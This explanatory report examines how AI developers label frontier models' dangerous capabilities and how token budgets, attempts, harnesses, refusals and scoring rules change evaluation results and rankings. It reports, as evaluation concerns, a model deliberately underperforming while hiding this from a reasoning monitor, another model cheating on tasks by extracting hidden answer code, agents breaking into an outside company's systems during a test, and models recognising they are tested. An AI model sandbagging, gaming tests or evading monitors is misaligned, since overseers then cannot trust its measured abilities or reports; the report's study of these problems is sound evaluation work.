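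The broadcaster CNA reported on 5 November that OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that the browser's maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. It had also helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. These numbers suggest great breadth, although "helped" doesn't specify how much of the work the researchers did. They also don't show how GPT-6 Cyber ranks against Astra, and neither do OpenAI's ratings, because both models are in its top category.

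### Doubt as the ground for a label

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold that requires them. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help with weapons that these safeguards are meant to guard against, so it could not show that the model was far enough from the threshold for ASL-2 safeguards to suffice.

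OpenAI reasoned similarly that summer about ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and GPT-5. It did not have definitive evidence that either model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated both as High. In February 2026, it did the same in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

A verdict of this kind is weak evidence of how capable the model is, because the doubt may come from weak tests as well as from a strong model. Suppose a dangerous ability could be measured from 0 to 100, with the threshold at 70. Good tests put model X at 60, with a standard deviation of 5. Poor tests put model Y at 40, with a standard deviation of 30. If the errors follow a normal distribution, X has about a 2 percent chance of being above the threshold and Y about a 16 percent chance. A company that tolerated no more than a 10 percent chance would give Y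 this verdict and clear X, although X is probably the more capable model.

The label also has a very wide range. ChatGPT agent and GPT-6 Astra were released about 14 months apart, and OpenAI treated both as High in biology. For Astra, it based the rating partly on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. It compared the results with indicative marks, which it had set from the performance of human experts:

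| Test | OpenAI's mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra often declined to answer, so OpenAI counts its refusals as successes, which gives an upper bound on what the model could have done. Astra passes three of the four marks with this adjustment and two without it. OpenAI also thinks the tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols tests may be saturated and is considering retiring both. That would leave one test that Astra passed and one that it failed. OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution, but said that laboratory trials with people might change that decision.

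#### The same doubt under different labels

OpenAI does not always apply a capability label when it cannot rule that capability out. It gave ChatGPT agent the High label on those grounds. But when it announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it did not yet classify the model as Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described Astra as having "reached" critical hacking abilities, although OpenAI had said only that it could not rule them out.

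When Google DeepMind cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it gives the model a separate designation, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", and adds safeguards (Google, *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025). Its judgement includes a safety margin for the limits of its tests and threat models. This designation is more informative than a plain "High" because readers can see that the company is unsure.

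Google's wording for Gemini 4 Argon is harder to interpret. In the summary of its safety report, which the AI blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was "approaching" the CCLs for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also could not rule this out for a TCL on stealth and situational awareness, which concerns a model's ability to evade human oversight. This is a weaker statement than "cannot rule out being at the CCL", because a model can approach a threshold and still be below it. Google may have meant the two phrases to be equivalent. If it did not, Argon might be below all three thresholds even on a pessimistic reading. thezvi found the report's presentation of the thresholds confusing.

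### What a negative verdict rules out

Google placed Gemini 3 Pro below CBRN uplift level 1 because the model gave accurate and occasionally usable information but generally left out the detail that low to medium resourced actors would need. Experts who tested the model by acting as attackers found that it mostly saved them time. The threshold doesn't cover well-funded teams of specialists, so the finding doesn't rule out that Gemini 3 Pro would help them.

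Google's finding on Gemini 3 Pro also depended on a new method. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the CBRN alert threshold. Google at first could not rule out that Deep Think had also reached the CCL, but concluded after later analysis that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro then scored better than Deep Think on part of LAB-Bench and about the same on a virology test, yet it did not reach the alert threshold. Google had meanwhile revised its framework to assess expected real-world harm more directly. The new method may well be more accurate, but Gemini 3 Pro's lower rating is not evidence that it knew less biology than Deep Think.

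Models with the same negative verdict can also differ considerably in capability. In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 challenges in an older hard set and none of 13 newer ones from start to finish. These results reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had stronger cyber capabilities and received the same verdict, according to the extract from Google's documentation in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

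OpenAI ruled out a Critical rating for Astra in biology using four prediction tests, which it treats as proxies for the ability to design new pathogens. In one, the model predicts how well variants of a virus shell will package genetic material. Astra's predictions had a correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, below the threshold of 0.600. In another, the model predicts how mutations change the function of a human protein, and Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. Astra also fell short of the thresholds in the other two tests, which concern how coronaviruses enter cells and how viruses that infect bacteria evolve.

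OpenAI calls these marks preliminary and expects to change them. It based the marks for the three newer tests on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. If it had set the packaging mark at 0.50, Astra would have passed that test with the same predictions. OpenAI also calls its results a lower bound on what the model can do, because better prompts, longer runs or further training might bring out more.

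A negative verdict could also be wrong if the model deliberately underperformed. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test about dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor reading its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11 percent of the answers Astra spoiled, but nearly all of those spoiled by GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it held back in the tests that decided its rating. But OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to hold back.

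Negative verdicts on AI research depend even more on judgement. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end, although it has begun to automate parts of the work with people still involved. According to The Next Web, Anthropic reported in August that its research had become significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that its clearest tests no longer registered improvements. Without such tests, the verdict depends on the company's estimate of its own speed.

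### The decision rule behind a label

A threshold defines what a company should look for. When the evidence is incomplete, the company also needs a decision rule, such as a probability above which it will apply the label. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe their rules in words. In practice, "cannot rule out" must mean that the probability is higher than the company will accept, because the literal meaning would cover any probability above zero, and almost every capable model would qualify.

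Suppose two companies use the same threshold, run the same tests on the same model, and agree, based on the results, that there is a 30 percent chance the model has crossed it. If the first company labels a model as over the threshold at a 10 percent chance and the second does so at 50 percent, only the first will label this one. A reader who saw only the labels would wrongly conclude that the companies disagreed about the model.

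If the companies have different models, the labels can rank the models in the wrong order. For example, if the first company's model has a 15 percent chance of having the capability and the second company's has a 45 percent chance, only the first model gets the label.

Neither rule is necessarily careless. Let *C* be the cost of the safeguards and *L* the harm they would prevent if the model were over the line. If the probability that the model is over the line is *p*, the safeguards are worth their cost when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which makes the cut-off for *p* equal to *C*/*L*. If the safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent $200 million of harm, the cut-off is 10 percent. If the same safeguards cost $100 million, perhaps because they would block many paying customers, it is 50 percent. A company that counted only harm to itself would use a smaller *L* than one that counted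 harm to everyone, so it would wait for more evidence. A label therefore depends on a company's policy about costs and responsibility as well as on a measurement.

How much a reader can infer from a label depends on the rule. Suppose that before any verdict the company's estimate could equally well be any probability from 0 to 100 percent, and that its estimates are accurate on average. The average chance that the model is over the line is then 50 percent, and the verdict changes it as follows:

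| Company's rule | If the model has the label | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Designate at 10 percent | 55% | 5% |
| Designate at 50 percent | 75% | 25% |
| Unknown, with either rule equally likely | 62% | 22% |

A cautious company's label raises the estimate only from 50 to 55 percent, because the company labels most models. The absence of a label is far more informative, since the company withholds it only when it is almost sure the model lacks the capability. The table's figures depend on its assumptions, but in general a stricter standard of evidence makes a label more informative and its absence less so. A reader who doesn't know which standard the company used has to average over the possible ones.

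When a company hasn't published its rule, readers can infer that it thought the chance was high enough to act on, but not much about how high. The company's stated reason helps, because "we found working attacks" supports a much higher probability than "we could not rule it out", even when both come with the same level. The safeguards may also help, since they show how much the company was willing to do in response to its doubt.

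### Reasons to label early and reasons to hold back

The case for early designation is strong when a mistake could be catastrophic. A company that treats a harmless model as dangerous loses some sales and annoys some researchers, but it can remove the label later, whereas it may not be able to undo the damage from treating a dangerous model as harmless. Testing also takes time, and laboratory trials with people take longer than a set of questions. A company that waited for proof before adding safeguards would have to delay every release or take the risk in the meantime.

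OpenAI's conduct in August supports this reading. After deciding that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and paused any work on the model that did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the computing power it uses to run the monitored models. It also reports great cost and delay to its research. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* suggests that this may have been the first time a leading AI company slowed down because of what its own model could do.

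The doubt about Astra was only part of why OpenAI tightened its controls, which included a two-week pause in some training. OpenAI also cites an incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. The tighter controls are therefore only partly evidence of caution about Astra's rating.

An early label can also benefit the company by building a reputation for candour and showing customers that the model is powerful. OpenAI introduced Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed and, in the next sentence, as its first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. The rating can also justify a restricted product. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber to vetted security customers through a programme called Daybreak Red, and a Critical rating both gives it a reason to restrict access and makes the model more attractive to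 those customers. Google likewise began by giving Argon to trusted cyber defenders. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* adds that Google wanted to avoid a dispute with the US government like the one over Anthropic's Mythos models.

None of this shows that a company inflated a rating. A company could make the same announcement out of caution or self-interest, so the announcement alone doesn't show its motive. Costly safeguards are better evidence of caution, because a company that only wanted publicity could have got it without them. OpenAI does fairly well by that measure, though it released Astra just 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical.

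The opposite incentive, to stay below a level once it brings delays, extra monitoring and restricted sales, is probably at least as important. A company could do so by raising the threshold, demanding more evidence before assigning the level, or testing less thoroughly. Anterola and colleagues argue that competition makes this worse, because when one company adopts a weaker trigger, or one that outsiders cannot check, its rivals face pressure to match it.

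Anthropic reworded CB-2, and Google adopted a new method for CBRN risks. Both changes left models below a level that they might have reached under the old approach. Each company gave a respectable reason, but outsiders have no good way to tell a genuine correction from a convenient one, because the company that faces the consequences of the label also chooses the wording, runs the tests and judges uncertain results. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but The Next Web noted that the trust had not asked for one.

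One way to weaken this incentive is to require some of the work whatever the verdict. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it expected its next models to come close to its AI research threshold, and it committed to writing sabotage risk reports for future frontier models, as quoted in SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026). Because of that commitment, Anthropic prepared a report on Claude Opus 4.6 despite a negative verdict. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed that Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3, but thought that its process for reaching such verdicts was breaking down and could not be relied on for Opus 5.

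## How testing effort changes the score

A developer's verdict starts from test scores, which depend partly on how hard the testers worked to bring out the model's ability. Researchers can measure this effect by testing the same model under different conditions, such as by changing its computing budget, the number of attempts, or the tools it can use. Two of the most striking results below, from ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games and METR's software tasks, show how sensitive scores can be to these conditions, but they measure general ability rather than danger.

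### Computing budget

Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and testers usually cap how many a model can use on each task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, raised that cap in experiments with the security company Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that a higher cap used to make little difference because models lost track of long tasks. Since November 2025, new models have made good use of caps 10 to 50 times higher than testers typically set. About 8 percent of AISI's private cyber tasks were solved only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher cap cost around $10, which many criminals could afford.

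A low token cap understates a model's ability most on long tasks. AISI measures cyber ability as a time horizon, here the length of task, in expert working time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

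The effect varies greatly by subject. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models larger budgets than testers typically use on five tests outside cybersecurity:

| Test | Typical budget, upper end (tokens) | Expanded budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
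| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are small partly because testers already allow large budgets on these tests. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these two tests by about 25 percent. HealthBench scores, however, barely moved even though the budget grew more than 600-fold. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. If so, a low token limit probably understates cyber ability more than biological knowledge, although neither study tested knowledge of biological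 weapons.

McFadyen and colleagues also examined earlier AISI results in cybersecurity. On a set of shorter hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it lacked the ability to go further, and Claude Mythos Preview after completing most of the steps.

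AISI still uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress over time. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this understates what the best models can do. But a common cap keeps the results comparable, and without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them.

### Number of attempts

If a model has a 10 percent chance of success on each try and the tries are independent, it has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. In general, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance of success on each try. A stronger model with a 30 percent chance per try would reach 97 percent over ten tries. But if one developer gave the stronger model one try and another gave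 the weaker model ten, the weaker model would appear to be ahead, by 65 percent to 30.

Tries are not independent when they fail for the same reason, such as a missing skill. Suppose two models each solve 10 of 100 tasks on the first try. One has a 10 percent chance of solving each task, so with ten tries per task it should solve about 65. The other always solves the same 10 tasks and never the other 90, so with ten tries it will still solve only 10.

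McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that had the same total budget. The ten runs raised the average success rate from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5 to 65.3 percent on FrontierMath, where some of the newest models did worse. Models could also submit answers repeatedly within a single run. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, 92 to 100 percent of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer.

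Earlier attempts can also change the target. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had made against the same system. In a defended network, a failed attack might instead alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

How much another try helps depends on what the model learns from the last one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points without it. Hackers often find out immediately whether an exploit works, but someone trying to grow a pathogen may wait days for a result and still not know which step went wrong. A score based on many tries is therefore probably more realistic for cyberattacks than for biology.

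A score that counts success within several tries also leaves the first-try success rate uncertain. The software developer Simon Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2 percent "within four attempts" on a test of reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. If the tries at each task were independent, Astra's average success rate on a single try could be anywhere from about 70 percent to 99.2 percent. It would be about 70 percent if Astra had the same chance of solving every task, and 99.2 percent if it always solved some tasks and never solved the rest.

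### Tools and scaffolding

A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and turns its output into actions. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it selected. It scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. With this second harness, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

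OpenAI had already argued for these features in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI argues that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, whereas OpenAI's own products keep it. ARC Prize prefers to compare developers with the Standard harness because it gives every model the same interface. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its harness probably gives a better idea of what a customer or an attacker could get from the model.

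Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates the difference between models. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, and The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had done so. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7 percent, so Astra's lead in the same harness was 55 points rather than 92.

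The same change of scaffold can also affect two developers' models very differently. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on questions for general-purpose assistants. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points and GPT-5.5's by only 6. The Opus figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. One scaffold also had a different web tool, so scaffold design may not explain the whole effect.

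An elaborate scaffold can lower a score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a multi-agent scaffold reduced accuracy on one part of a social bias test from 84.9 to 67.9 percent. The test didn't measure dangerous capability, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more complicated set-up will improve a model's performance.

Researchers disagree about how often changing the scaffold changes the order of models. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated that agreement between rankings from two scaffolds would range from 0.15 to 0.85 depending on the benchmark, where 1 is perfect agreement. Adding tasks of the same kind hardly helps, because the uncertainty comes from having tried so few scaffolds. Even an infinite number of tasks would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most about 0.10. By contrast, *Efficient Benchmarking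 of AI Agents* (2026) found that across eight benchmarks a new scaffold changed the scores but roughly preserved the order.

Both findings could be right. The second is about the overall ranking of a whole population of agents, and a few scaffolds that strongly favour one model have little effect on that ranking. A ranking of 50 models can stay mostly the same while models next to each other swap places, and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind often rank next to each other.

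Some apparent scaffold effects are due to chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 27 points, or four tasks on a test of only 15. Rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing changed moved its score by 13 points.

### Refusals

If a model refuses a dangerous task, an ordinary test counts the refusal as a failure, even if the model could have done the task. The score then measures the model's safeguards as well as its ability. An attacker may be able to get round the refusal. Anterola and colleagues point out that people who can download a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can remove its safety layers altogether.

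Refusals could have lowered Astra's scores on OpenAI's biology tests by at most 27 points, with the largest possible effect on the tacit knowledge test. Comparing the same model's scores with and without refusals would measure their effect directly. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards, but METR's published summary doesn't compare their scores. The effect of refusals is therefore much less certain than the effect of budgets or harnesses.

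How much effort testers should put in depends on the attacker they have in mind. A novice with a chatbot subscription can't retrain a model to stop refusing, but a well-funded group might be able to. OpenAI's framework says the resources used for elicitation should reflect those available to the actors in each threat model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits OpenAI for this but calls for more detail on what those resources are. Two developers could both test in good faith but put in very different amounts of effort because they have different attackers in mind.

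### Scoring rules

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it treated such attempts:

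| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust, but they could change how models from different developers rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the usual rule puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success would put it far above Opus. METR doubts that Sol is significantly beyond other leading models, so the highest estimate probably overstates its programming ability. For cybersecurity, though, the usual rule may discard useful evidence, since breaking into a test to find the answers is a kind of hacking.

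The score also depends on which of a model's answers is counted. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most tests, especially HealthBench, where models sometimes found a good answer and then abandoned it. Crediting any correct answer makes sense if the user can recognise it, as with a working exploit. But it overstates the help a novice would get from ten laboratory protocols if only one works and the novice can't tell which.

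### When a model recognises the test

A larger budget and better tools can reveal an ability only if the model uses it. A model that recognises a test might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that testers may then underestimate its ability to cause harm. The concern has some basis in current models. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation it was in, and when OpenAI told Astra to underperform, the model usually did so without being caught.

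A low score is even more ambiguous if the model might be holding back. Suppose testers think there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. Their test reveals the ability 90 percent of the time if the model tries, and a model without the ability always fails. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 9 percent. If a model with the ability would hold back 30 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 27 percent.

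A model may recognise a test without performing differently. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), prompts that sounded like a test made one small open model write longer reasoning and follow formats more closely, but had little effect on how well it solved problems. A larger model might respond differently.

There is also no dependable way to correct a score for the model recognizing that it is being tested. One method is to find a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates test-like prompts from ordinary ones. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) shows that the result depends on which prompts the researchers choose. Much of the apparent signal also comes from superficial features of the text, so even a pattern built to contain no information about testing recovered much of each published score.

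### When a gap between two developers is large enough

Suppose developer A's model scores *a* and developer B's scores *b*, with A ahead. More testing effort could reverse the ranking only by raising B's score, since raising A's would widen the lead. If *e* is the most that more effort could add to B's score, A stays ahead when *a* > *b* + *e*, provided that A's score is genuine and the gap is too large to be chance. The less effort that went into testing B's model, the larger *e* is likely to be.

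On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scores 62.7 percent with the plain harness and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 38.3 percent with the better settings, so the choice of harness doesn't explain Astra's lead. The two scores come from different sets of games, but this probably favours Sol, which scored higher on the public games than in the official results with the same type of harness. Both models come from OpenAI, so this is not a comparison between developers.

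Many smaller gaps between models would disappear if both were tested with the same budget. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold. If a rival scored 25 percent with 50 million tokens, it would appear to lead the first model's 2-million-token score by 20 points, but it would trail by 5 points if both had 50 million. When AISI raised the budget for its cyber tests from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the measured time horizons became six or seven times as long. A budget difference of that size could therefore account for all of a threefold lead. A twentyfold lead would be hard to explain by budget alone, though a poor scaffold or too few attempts might account for some of the rest.

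These figures can't simply be added to find *e*, because most of the experiments changed one factor at a time. A larger budget may be very valuable with one harness but nearly useless with another that makes the model forget its work. Sandbagging is even harder to account for, because it could hide an ability completely.

Testing models under equal conditions removes the unfair advantage, but their ranking can still depend on the token budget. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points to a model's success rate, and newer models tend to gain more per doubling. If model A scores 30 percent with 2 million tokens and gains 2 points per doubling, while model B scores 20 percent and gains 5, B overtakes A at about 20 million tokens. A developer or regulator worried about ordinary criminals might reasonably look at the lower budget, and one worried about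 states at the higher. Both would need results at several budgets, but developers often publish only one score and do not consistently state the limits used in the test.

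## What system cards disclose about their tests

Readers can adjust for differences in testing only if developers publish their test conditions. Suppose one developer reports that model A scored 40 percent on a hacking test with a budget of 50 million tokens, and another reports that model B scored 30 percent but doesn't give the budget. B's testers might have allowed anything from 2 million to 50 million tokens. If each doubling of the budget would add 4 points, B would score between 30 and 49 percent with A's budget. Readers outside the company therefore can't tell whether B scored lower because it is less capable or because it had a smaller budget. Publishing B's budget would reduce that range to a single estimate.

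A reader needs to know which version of the model the developer tested, whether the developer removed the model's refusals, and what tools and how many attempts it allowed the model. To interpret the score, the reader also needs to know how well people do on the same test, how large the margin of error is, whether anyone outside the company ran tests, and what result would have put the model over the threshold.

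### OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra

The table shows which of these details OpenAI gives in its written descriptions of three Astra tests. The virology questions come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks.

| Detail | Virology troubleshooting | ExploitBench | Attacks supervised by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Partly: Astra, no exact version | Partly: Astra, no exact version | Partly: Astra, no exact version |
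| Refusals | Stated: left in, then counted as successes | Absent | Absent |
| Tools | Absent | Stated: source code, patch, debugging tools | Stated: web access, debugging tools, up to 64 subagents |
| Budget | Partly: estimated cost | Partly: reasoning effort | Partly: reasoning effort and hours taken |
| Attempts | Absent | Stated: five per flaw | Absent |
| Human baseline | Stated: 36 virologists | Absent | Absent |
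| Outside tester | Stated: SecureBio ran its own version | Partly: Irregular ran different tests | Partly: Irregular ran different tests |
| Result that would trigger the threshold | Partly: an indicative score, one of four | Absent | Partly: the wording of the threshold |

The supervised attacks are some of the main evidence for Astra's Critical rating, and OpenAI describes them in useful detail. The experts could watch Astra but not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra first broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public release.

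OpenAI doesn't say how many targets it used, however. It tested Astra on widely used, hardened software "including" a browser and an operating system. If those were the only two targets, Astra succeeded every time, but if it also failed on eight others, its success rate was 20 percent, which would be much weaker evidence for a threshold that requires exploits for "many" systems. OpenAI also published outside results from Irregular that complicate the rating. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

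How a developer scores refusals can decide whether a model passes a biology test. Astra passed OpenAI's tacit knowledge test because OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which gave Astra 90 percent. Counting them as failures would have given it 63 percent. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give Astra about 86 percent on this test. If another company reported 75 percent without saying how it scored refusals, readers wouldn't know which of these figures to compare it with.

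OpenAI's text gives no margins of error for the biology scores, but it gives the number of questions, so readers can estimate the margins themselves. On the test of errors in published protocols, Astra scored 45.37 percent on 108 questions, with refusals counted as successes. If the questions are a random sample of possible ones, the standard error is √(0.4537 × 0.5463 / 108), or 4.8 points, and the 95 percent range runs from about 36 to 55 percent, which includes OpenAI's mark of 54 percent. So with refusals counted this way, Astra's only failure among the four tests could be due to chance. The mark is also uncertain, because OpenAI set it at the 80th percentile of scores from 19 scientists, and one or two stronger recruits could have raised it.

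Even scores from two OpenAI cards are not always comparable. After publishing the GPT-5.6 Sol card, OpenAI changed how it scored ExploitBench, which slightly raised the results. On another cyber test, it replaced the public grader, which couldn't accurately trace a crash to its cause. OpenAI disclosed both changes, so readers know not to compare the new scores with the old ones.

### Anthropic's latest models

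In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply to use Mythos 5.2 in those fields. A hacking score for Mythos therefore doesn't show what an ordinary Fable user could do, so readers can't interpret the score without knowing which version Anthropic tested.

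Anthropic gives some of the conditions for its cyber tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can rediscover 1,829 published software flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent of them. Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3 percent with its safeguards disabled, so blocked requests didn't lower its score. With so many flaws, the difference is too large to be chance, but either model may have learned about some of them in training because they were already public.

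Anthropic also relayed a comparison with other developers' models that readers cannot check. An unnamed security firm reported that every other frontier model it had tested missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Readers don't know which models the firm tested, how much effort it put into each, or how many bugs those models found that Mythos missed. If they found just as many, the models would differ in which bugs they find rather than in how many.

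Naming an outside tester is likewise only part of a disclosure. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and the company Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design as testers of Opus 5.5. In the summary of that model's system card, Anthropic says external testing supported its verdict on AI research, but a reader would need the scores and conditions to judge how strongly the tests supported it.

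The details that companies publish can be wrong. On 11 June 2026, two days after publishing the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the effort setting it had reported for Fable's best result on a business simulation. It also credited an outside organisation, CAIS, with contributing to a virology evaluation. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the test. Neither the simulation nor the health test measures dangerous capabilities, but similar mistakes could affect tests that do.

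### Audits against a reporting standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin and colleagues propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Its 28 criteria cover how the test relates to a threat, how its makers built and graded it, how testers elicited the model's ability, how the model and people performed, and how the developer interpreted the results.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied this standard to three reports from spring 2025. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little to assess. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately, and all three authors then settled any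 disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

| Detail | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human scores on the virology test | Stated | Stated | Absent |
| Confidence intervals on the virology test | Absent | Absent | Stated |
| Example question from any test | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Full account of elicitation | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Result that would disprove the company's conclusion | Absent | Absent | Absent |

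Of the 23 criteria in the results, eight were fully met by at least one company for some test, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any company. Reporting varied even within the o3 report, where OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but 8 of 22 for another. For the other companies' best-reported tests, the figures were 11 of 23 for Anthropic and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind.

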